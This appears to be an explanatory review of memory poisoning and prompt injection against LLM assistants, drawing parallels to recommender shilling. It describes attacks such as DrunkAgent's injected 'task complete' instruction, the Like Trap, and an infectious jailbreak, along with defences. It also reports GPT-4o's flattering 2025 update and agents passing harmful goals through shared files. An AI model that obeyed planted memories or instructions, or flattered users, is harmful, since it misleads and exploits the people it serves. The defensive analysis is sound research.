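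Frequent retraining could also help attackers learn what works. daily.dev reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, used user feedback to release a new version of its model every five hours. Nguyen and colleagues' trial-and-error attack, AGAS, would take less than four days at that pace, instead of four months on a site that updates weekly. An attacker would still have to detect the effect of a few votes in a model that many other people are changing.

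### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Feedback has already skewed a major assistant's behavior without any attacker. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and in its early assessment OpenAI believed that this reward, together with several other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI also found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse.

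The usual tests didn't stop the release. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the positive results. O'Donovan and Smyth's trust scores also looked good until someone attacked the system.

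OpenAI recognized the problem within about two days because it affected conversations on almost any subject. A planted preference for one hotel chain would appear only when people asked about hotels, and most of them would have no reason to find the answer strange. If the preference changed one answer in 10,000, it would still change 100,000 answers in every billion.

### When agents share what they learn

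The assistants described earlier keep a separate memory for each account, but some experimental systems let agents learn from each other's work. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested one called ShareMem. Each user's agent writes down reusable procedures, such as how to book a ticket on a particular website, and a language model merges them into a shared collection. Users' preferences stay private. For each task, the agent receives up to five procedures from its own collection and the shared one.

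On recorded web-browsing tasks, sharing procedures between users raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. In a test with one of the models, the gain was 4.1 points when users had no experience of the website, but it disappeared when they had plenty. So agents benefit most from other people's procedures where they have the fewest of their own. An attacker would probably find it easiest to mislead them there too, because they have little to compare a false procedure with.

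Hu and colleagues tested the effect of bad data, though not of a deliberate attack. When they replaced human demonstrations with agents' less reliable attempts, the proportion of correct steps fell by 5.9 percentage points with shared memory and by 1.5 points without it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents without shared memory had no procedures for the test websites, so the bad data had less to disrupt. Still, these were ordinary mistakes, and deliberately misleading procedures could do more damage.

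Merging procedures could help or hurt an attacker. In coding tests with three groups of 20 simulated users, keeping every procedure produced collections of 462 to 493 entries, while merging reduced them to 40, 17 and 1. Merging might discard a false procedure that conflicts with many procedures from honest users, but if one survives in a collection that small, nearly every agent will receive it. An agent may then follow it exactly, whereas a nearest-neighbour recommender can dilute a fake profile by averaging it with 19 real ones.

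The researchers also tried sharing preferences labeled with the user they came from. Agents sometimes applied one user's preference to another, despite the labels and explicit instructions not to. If Ana's assistant can mistake an honest colleague's preference for hers, it might also mistake a fake account's preference for hers.

Dong and colleagues showed with their MINJA attack that an ordinary user can deliberately poison a shared memory. It is less clear how far the effect would spread among many users, because Dash and colleagues excluded shared memory from their benchmark and Hu and colleagues' largest test had 56 users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a much larger simulation from 2024, in which researchers spread an "infectious jailbreak" through populations of up to a million agents. This is an input that makes a model break its safety rules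 and pass the input on. The agents chatted in random pairs. If every chat passed on the infection, the number of infected agents would nearly double each round at first, and the infection could spread from one agent to about 1,000 in ten rounds.

That differs from shilling because the attacker needs only one entry point, and the agents then spread the attack themselves. But the simulated agents all used the same older model, LLaVA-1.5, and real assistants don't chat with random strangers. The survey also reports that in 2026, some agents passed harmful goals to others through shared files after researchers had turned off the agents' memory feature. A company that protects only that feature could therefore miss attacks that spread through files.

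Keeping each user's entries separate would stop this kind of spread through memory. In tests the survey describes, splitting the store by user, filtering entries by owner and checking ownership after retrieval each stopped one user's entries from reaching another. But keeping each user's procedures separate would also remove the benefit of sharing them.

### A product description that stops a recommender learning

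Some experimental recommenders give every user and every product its own language-model agent. The product's agent starts with the seller's description and rewrites its memory as it learns which users like the product. *Get the Agents Drunk* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacked three such systems with DrunkAgent, which changes only the description.

The new description has two parts. One is advertising copy, which a program improves by testing versions on a surrogate recommender and combining those that rank highest. The other is a prompt injection that tells the product's agent its task is complete and it should output only the advertising copy. The agent then stops learning from users, so its memory keeps the seller's text.

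Each recommender ranked the target with nine other products. A random order would put the target first 10% of the time. The table shows how often each recommender put it first.

| Recommender | CDs, before → after | Office products, before → after | Musical instruments, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5% → 40% | 3% → 24% | 4% → 23% |
| With a search of past records | 5% → 31% | 5% → 18% | 2% → 13% |
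| Using the order of past choices | 4% → 49% | 3% → 14% | 1% → 14% |

The target rarely came second or third. With the basic recommender, it was in the top three in 43% of CD rankings, only slightly more often than it came first. An assistant that offers a single suggestion would therefore still pass on nearly the full effect of the attack.

This attack needs no fake accounts, since a seller already controls the product's description. Disappointed buyers normally limit shilling, but a product agent with a frozen memory can't learn from them. Overall recommendation quality changed little, so an operator watching the average could miss this attack as well. Paraphrasing the descriptions with another model didn't stop the attack, and made it stronger for office products.

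The experiments used only about 100 users per data set and GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model. Newer models may be harder to fool with such an obvious injection, and a shop could search product descriptions for injected instructions. Most shopping sites also don't give each product its own agent.

### An agent that likes its way into a trap

An assistant may also use a recommender on its user's behalf, for example to run a social media account. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, show how an attacker can exploit the assistant's own likes. In their simulated network, the score of post $p$ for user $u$ is

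$$s(u,p)=\text{sim}(u,p)\left(1+\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{q\in L}\text{sim}(p,q)\right)$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two texts are, the user's text is their profile description, and $L$ contains the last five posts the assistant liked.

Suppose an honest post has a similarity of 0.8 to Ana's profile and a planted post has 0.7. Before her assistant likes anything, the honest post ranks higher. The assistant then likes five posts with a similarity of 0.9 to the planted post but 0.55 to the honest one. The planted post now ranks higher, with a score of 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 compared with 0.8 × 1.55 = 1.24 for the honest one.

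To get those likes, the attacker writes posts in five stages. The first stage closely matches the user's interests, and each later stage moves a little further from those interests. The attacker publishes all the posts at once, and the assistant's likes for each stage help posts from the next stage appear in its feed.

Xing, He and Li tested this with 50 user profiles, 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones. In each of 400 rounds, the recommender picked the 100 highest-scoring posts and showed the assistant ten of them at random. Across six models, posts from the last stage took an average of 179 to 248 rounds to first fill half of the feed. The attack followed a similar pattern on OpenClaw.

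The user's own assistant really does like the planted posts, so this attack ends as profile pollution even though the attacker never writes to the user's history. A detector that looks for fake accounts or forged likes would find neither. The planted posts didn't have to be unusually persuasive, since GPT-5.4-nano liked them about as often as it liked ordinary posts.

The simulation probably makes the attack look easier than it would be on a real network. It removes each post once the assistant has liked it, so the supply of relevant honest posts shrinks, while a real network constantly receives new ones. It also ignores posts' age and popularity. Its 200 planted posts made up about 9% of the total, a far larger share than Lam and Riedl's 25 bots.

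The attacker also has to know the user's profile and write posts to match it. At 200 posts per person, targeting a million people individually would take 200 million posts. One set of posts might work on everyone with similar interests, as the segment attack did on horror fans, but the experiment tested each user separately.

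## Which recommender defences carry over to assistants?

Each defence that works for recommenders depends on the data a recommender has. A shilling detector needs many ordinary profiles to compare with a suspicious one, and the Influence Limiter needs honest ratings from the user it protects. An assistant has much less of both. But its software can record whether a piece of information came from the user or from a web page, which a film site's ratings don't show.

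### No crowd to compare with

A detector that has no crowd averages can compare a new memory only with the same person's earlier ones. Suppose Ana's assistant has stored 40 memories of meat dishes she has cooked, and then adds "Ana is vegetarian". That entry is the most unusual one stored, but if she has changed her diet, it is also the most useful. A planted entry such as "Ana prefers Airline X" can be far less conspicuous, because it contradicts nothing if she has never mentioned an airline.

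Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a dozen defences on 1,227 poisoning cases with ten language models. Their benchmark, *MemPoison*, is unrelated to the attack of the same name. The table shows how often a false memory produced the answer the attacker wanted.

| Defence | One false memory | Claim split across several memories | Memory that waits for a trigger | All cases | Correct answers without an attack |
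|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% | 94.4% |
| Filter out unusual memories | 41% | 20% | 54% | 43% | 94.0% |
| Check consistency before storing | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% | 93.7% |
| Language model judges each memory | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% | 93.8% |
| Consistency, unusualness and source reliability together | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% | 93.8% |

Looking for unusual entries did almost nothing against a single false memory. The consistency check did much better, probably because in many cases the false memory replaces a fact the assistant already has, such as a server's address. The check was weaker when the attacker split the claim into pieces that each looked harmless, such as that there are two servers, that the new one is faster, and what its address is. It also let through instructions that only take effect later, such as copying an outsider on the end-of-month financial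 report.

The last column hardly changes, but it comes from runs in which nobody added a false memory. It doesn't measure how often the consistency check would reject a real change of mind, such as Ana's new diet.

### Filters that read each memory

Companies already use prompt injection detectors, which look for text that gives an assistant orders. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of the attacks with visible patterns such as commands, but only 42.5% of those disguised as ordinary facts or records of past successes. Another detector, DataFilter, flagged 53% of harmless texts and only 23% of attacks. Retraining a third detector on memory attacks increased the share it caught from 38% to 48%, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.3%.

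Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare, as it was when detecting fake profiles in recommender systems. If one text in 1,000 contains an attack, PromptArmor would flag about 15 harmless texts for every attack it caught.

Polite wording also helps attackers avoid detection. Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor on two versions of their GhostWriter messages. It detected 85% of the messages worded as orders and 6% of those worded as polite requests or false statements of fact.

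A false memory may also contain nothing suspicious. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) added three short false conversations to an assistant's memory for each of 120 questions. One gave a user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 instead of 20, an error a filter could catch only if it already had the correct number. The write filter tested had caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a standard collection, but it stopped none of the 360 false memories. These made up 1.2% of the store and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

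*SMSR* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit. It argues that if a fixed filter judges a memory only from its text and the user's request, an attacker with unlimited attempts can always find a harmful memory that passes. The argument assumes that fluent text exists close to any request's embedding. This worst-case result doesn't predict how often real attackers would succeed, but it is a good reason to give the filter information beyond the text.

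Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, also considers the source. In its middle setting, a language model gives each candidate memory four scores from 0 to 1: usefulness $u$, trust $r$, how much the memory resembles an instruction $t$, and how identifiable its origin is $o$. The system stores the memory if

$$0.6u+0.4r>0.4\quad\text{and}\quad t(1-o)<0.6$$

An instruction has $t=1$ and an untrusted email has $o=0.2$, so "always book Airline X" in such an email scores 0.8 on the second test and fails. But a preference has $t=0.5$, so "Ana prefers Airline X" can never score above 0.5, even if its origin is completely unknown. A plain fact always scores 0. This may help explain why the middle setting still let most of the attacks into memory.

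In the strictest setting, one model applies a seven-point checklist and a second looks for signs that the attack has manipulated the first. Llama 3.1 8B still stored 77% of attacks under this setting, while three other models stored an average of 15%. When Torres and colleagues also screened memories at retrieval, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on those three models, and 20% on Llama.

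### The same memory in a thousand accounts

An assistant's provider can see patterns across users that no single user can. Suppose 2,000 people click the same poisoned button and half of their assistants store the request. Each victim would find only one plausible memory about a trusted website, but the provider would have 1,000 nearly identical memories, all created just after someone opened the same link. Group detectors for shilling are designed to find this kind of coordination.

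Microsoft came close to testing this idea. The prompts it found from 31 companies had similar wording, and it published search queries for AI assistant links that contain words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "in future conversations". Security teams can run these queries on emails, Teams messages and records of who clicked the links. But the queries search links, not stored memories, so they can't show how many planted memories a provider would find or how many genuine ones it would flag.

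Accounts can also share a preference without any attack, since many people like the same large airline and thousands may save the same tip from a popular newsletter. A shared link is therefore better evidence of an attack than a shared preference. Attackers could respond by having a language model reword the request for each visitor, and an attacker who emails a single target leaves no group of accounts to detect. Cross-account detection works better against advertising campaigns, which need many victims to be worthwhile, than against targeted theft.

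It also raises a privacy problem, since the provider would be comparing people's private memories. The provider could reduce this problem by starting from suspicious links and examining only the memories that assistants stored after users opened those links. It could then quarantine a planted memory in every affected account, including those whose owners never noticed it.

### Letting a memory inform but not decide

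In Resnick and Sami's defence, each account earns influence by improving the target user's predictions. An assistant rarely gets enough feedback for this. In the earlier example, an honest account needed 73 shared films to reach full influence. Ana may book three flights a year, and she can't rate the airline she didn't fly with.

The Influence Limiter caps only an account's net damage. Resnick and Sami contrast this with voting systems that put a fixed limit on how much any participant can change. A fixed limit makes more sense for an assistant that can spend money, because good suggestions don't make up for a stolen payment.

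Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes such a limit. The system sets a memory's authority when it stores it, according to where the memory came from:

| Source of the memory | What the memory may do |
|---|---|
| The user or a trusted tool | Support an action, such as a payment |
| The assistant's own notes | Inform answers |
| Web pages, emails and other outside content | Appear in an answer with its source, but not authorize an action |

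Suppose Ana's assistant summarized an article in May and stored "Vendor X is the best invoicing service". In June she asks it to find an invoicing service and sign her up.

1. The memory still carries the label "web page", even though the assistant wrote the sentence in its own words.
2. The assistant may write that an article she read in May recommended Vendor X, and may explain the features the article described.
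3. When it tries to pay Vendor X, the system checks whether an outside memory led to that choice of payee.
4. If so, the system looks for support from two independent trusted sources, such as her company's supplier register and her bank. Three more web pages praising Vendor X would count for nothing.
5. Without that support, the assistant has to ask Ana. If she approves a payment of $20 to Vendor X, her approval covers that payment once.

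The scheme targets what Louck calls laundering, in which an untrusted claim comes to look trustworthy. This can happen when the assistant summarizes a page, when a trusted tool repeats what the page claimed, or when an attacker plants the same claim in several places. In Louck's tests on eight models, existing defences let through up to 68% of laundering attacks. The scheme stopped all of them, including some by attackers who knew how it worked, and still allowed the legitimate actions in the test. An automated check of all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system also found no way around the rule. These guarantees hold only if the system labels each source correctly.

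They also cover only actions the assistant takes. If it recommends Vendor X and Ana signs up herself, the attack has still succeeded. Most of the companies in Microsoft's study wanted biased answers, which Louck acknowledges the scheme reduces but doesn't eliminate.

An assistant could use the Influence Limiter's with-and-without comparison by preparing its recommendation both with and without the memories that came from outside. If Vendor X comes first only when the assistant uses those memories, Ana should know. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this could work. When they removed the false memories and ran the corrupted cases again, between 89% and 96% of the answers became correct, depending on the type of attack. However, they knew which memories to remove, while an assistant would have to leave out all the unconfirmed ones together. That would take one extra run but could also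 remove useful information.

### What can serve as the honest check?

Forged ratings defeat the Influence Limiter, but an assistant's history can mislead without further forgery. If a planted preference has led the assistant to book Airline X for Ana three times, her history contains three real bookings that seem to confirm the preference. That Ana hasn't complained is only weak evidence that the preference is hers, because she may never have seen the alternatives.

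A more reliable check has to come through a channel that the attacker can't write to. Louck relies on the user's approval of a specific action. A casual "yes" in a conversation isn't enough, because some attacks in Dash and colleagues' benchmark are triggered by that word. The approval therefore names the tool, the payee and the amount, and becomes invalid if any of them changes.

Ana's own words can also mislead if some are missing. Suppose she writes "Book Airline X" and then "Wait, compare prices first". A summary that quotes only the first message contains a permission she has withdrawn. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a check that accepts a user's messages only if all those from the session are present and in order. It also cites research in which memory software recorded permissions that users had never given, even without an attack.

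Corrections, refund requests and complaints are useful evidence because a distant seller can't easily forge them. But they arrive late and mostly after obvious failures. The assistant could get better evidence by occasionally preparing a list of options without using unconfirmed memories. If Ana keeps choosing Airline X from such a list, she probably does prefer it.

### Outvoting a false source

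PORE protects recommendation lists by letting many small recommenders vote. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) uses a similar idea for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages that a search has found. The method, RobustRAG, works like this:

1. Divide the passages into separate groups.
2. Have the model answer the question from each group alone.
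3. Combine the answers in a way that limits how much any one of them can change the result.

Suppose a search finds ten passages about which country hosted an event, and the model answers from each one separately. Seven answers are Portugal, two are Spain, and one passage gives no answer. A corrupted passage can change only its own vote. If an attacker rewrites two of the Portugal passages, Portugal still wins by five to four, but with three it loses by four to five. The answer is therefore certifiably safe against any two corrupted passages, whatever they contain. In general, an answer with $a$ votes against a runner-up with $b$ is safe against $k$ corrupted passages if

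$$a-k>b+k$$

Free-form answers are harder, because two correct answers may use different words and the method can't simply count matching ones.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) samples overlapping subsets instead of making separate groups. In its standard test, the search returns eight texts, one of them poisoned, and the method samples subsets of three. Of the 56 possible subsets, 35 leave out the poisoned text, so most of the samples should be clean.

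Voting only works if most of the relevant sources are genuine. *PRA-RAG* uses collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, where several texts may support the same fact, but Ana's memory might contain only one sentence about airlines. With one vote for the true answer and none for any other, the formula gives no protection against even one corrupted memory, since $1-1$ is not greater than $0+1$. If the attacker instead adds three copies of a false preference, they outvote the true one three to one.

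In Karunanidhi's attack, false memories filled only three of the 15 places in the retrieved material, but most of the other twelve memories probably had nothing to do with the question. They might therefore not have outvoted the false ones. An assistant can still use voting for questions that independent websites can answer, such as which airline has the lowest fare to Lisbon, but not to find out which airline Ana likes, because she is the only independent source.

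### Making trust expensive instead of accounts

Making accounts harder to create doesn't protect an assistant's memory from an attacker who needs only a web page or an email to reach it. Such an attacker lacks access to a trusted channel, so the assistant has to record which channel each memory came through. It must base that record on how the text arrived, not on any claim in the text about its origin.

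One way to use provenance is to give trusted memories a bonus when the system ranks them for retrieval. Karunanidhi tested a memory system that does this. Leaving out some smaller terms, its score is

$$\text{score}=w_s\times\text{similarity}+w_t\times\text{trust}$$

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted outside content. The system came with $w_s=0.60$ and $w_t=0.15$, and Karunanidhi also tried 0.45 and 0.35. The table applies both settings to two requests from Ana.

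| Request | Memory | Similarity | Original score | Score with more weight on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which airline do I like? | Her true preference, from a chat | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| | False preference, from a web page | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| When is my flight? | Flight time, from the airline's email | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| | An old chat about holidays | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The original setting ranks the false preference first. The other setting corrects this but ranks an irrelevant chat above the email with the answer.

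Karunanidhi found the same two problems in the full tests. Under attack, the assistant answered 30% of questions correctly without the trust bonus, 32% with the bonus at its original setting and 47.5% with more weight on trust. But when there was no attack and the true answers came from untrusted sources, the heavier weight cut correct answers from 86% to 4%. Most of the failures were harmless because the assistant said it didn't know.

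Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many places untrusted memories can take, instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this. A limit of three places in 15 would still leave room for all three false memories in the attack. The system would also need to show the model where each memory came from and restrict what each could do.

Some systems let trust decline with age. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores only entries with a high enough trust score, then gradually lowers the score because old information is more likely to be wrong. In Gao and colleagues' tests, this approach cut successful attacks from 63% to 27%. But decay could help the attacker when a fact is permanent. If the memory of Ana's nut allergy starts with a trust score of 0.9 and loses 10% of its trust each month, its score falls to 0.25 after a year, well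 below a fresh false memory with a score of 0.6.

AM-Sentry's retrieval screen separates facts from instructions and discards instructions from untrusted sources, so "always book Airline X" on a web page would have no effect. But "Airline X has the lowest fares to Lisbon" is a factual claim and could lead to the same booking. All the false memories in Karunanidhi's attack were claims of this kind.

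### Do people check what an assistant remembers?

Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's memories, delete any they don't remember creating, and consider clearing everything after clicking a questionable link.

The first part of that advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because people don't deliberately create most of the memories an assistant stores about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had created 96% of its participants' memory entries without a detectable command from the user. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 95% of 7,051 memory updates were automatic. An entry Ana never asked for is therefore probably not an attack. She has to judge whether it is true, and a well-chosen false preference will sound plausible.

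In interviews for *Ghost of the past* (2024), 30 of 40 users had been unaware when ChatGPT added memories without an explicit notification. All 40 wanted more control, but they might not use it regularly. None of these three studies tested whether people could pick out a planted memory.

*What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that current controls rely on users to notice what a system shouldn't have kept and fix it one memory at a time. It also cites research in which people rated chatbots more highly when they could see what the chatbots remembered. Showing users this list could make them less likely to catch mistakes if they trust it without reading it.

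Deleting a false entry also leaves behind any copies of it and any memories based on it. Suppose Ana discovers a false memory a month after her assistant stored it. In that month, the assistant has added 200 other memories, four of them based on the false one. Restoring a backup from just before the false memory was stored would remove all five bad memories but also lose 196 good ones. If the system has recorded which memories came from which, it can remove only the five. But laundering can break that record, so the system has to copy the source label to every new memory that uses an old one.

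Liu and colleagues propose profiles that users can control in more detail. People could see which entries they had stated and which the assistant had inferred, limit an entry to certain situations or a certain period, and reverse changes. Ana's profile might show that she asked for aisle seats on business trips, and that the assistant inferred her airline preference from an article and can't use it for bookings. These controls would make a profile quicker to review, but someone would still have to review it. Liu and colleagues present the proposal as a research agenda and have not tested it.

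### What strict limits cost

The main argument against all these limits is that they could remove the benefit of memory. Much of the information that makes an assistant useful comes from outside sources. Ana's flight confirmation arrives by email from the airline, just as an advertisement would, and an assistant that ignored untrusted email couldn't tell her when to leave for the airport.

In most measurements, the defences reduced answer quality only slightly. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the combined defence cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 63% to 11%, while accuracy without an attack fell by less than a percentage point. AM-Sentry lowered most models' answer-quality scores by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

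*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured only the drawbacks of four defences, by running them on ordinary conversations with no attacks. None of them measurably reduced accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Together they used 4.5% more tokens. One of them, a source check, could not have blocked anything, because every message in the data counted as the user's own.

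As with recommenders, average accuracy did not show all of the harm. One of Bhowmik's defences used a language model to decide whether to trust each retrieved memory, without giving it the question or the original conversation. The defence dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. In a sample of 50 dropped memories, only two gave any reason for suspicion, and 26 were relevant to the question. Only three of those 26 losses turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

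These tests mostly measure whether an assistant can recall facts and complete tasks, not whether its suggestions suit the user less well, which is the drawback that matters most for personalization. AM-Sentry's strictest checklist gives its worst vulnerability score to a memory that could change the assistant's behaviour, but a preference is useful only because it changes that behaviour.

The security results may also be too favourable. Torres et al. and Karunanidhi tested attackers who didn't adapt to the defence, so the lower attack rates they found may not last once attackers do adapt. Several recommender defences became less effective in this way. Yang et al. left systematic tests of defences on their MemoryDojo benchmark to future work.

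Limiting what a memory can be used for keeps useful information that would be lost by refusing to store it. Ana's assistant can use the airline's email to tell her when her flight leaves without letting it affect which airline she flies with next time. Limiting use also means fewer interruptions than asking her to confirm every memory. If the assistant takes in ten memories a week from outside sources, confirming each one would mean 520 questions a year, and she would probably start approving them without reading. If it asked only when a purchase depended on an unconfirmed memory, and that happened twice a month, she would get 24 questions a year.
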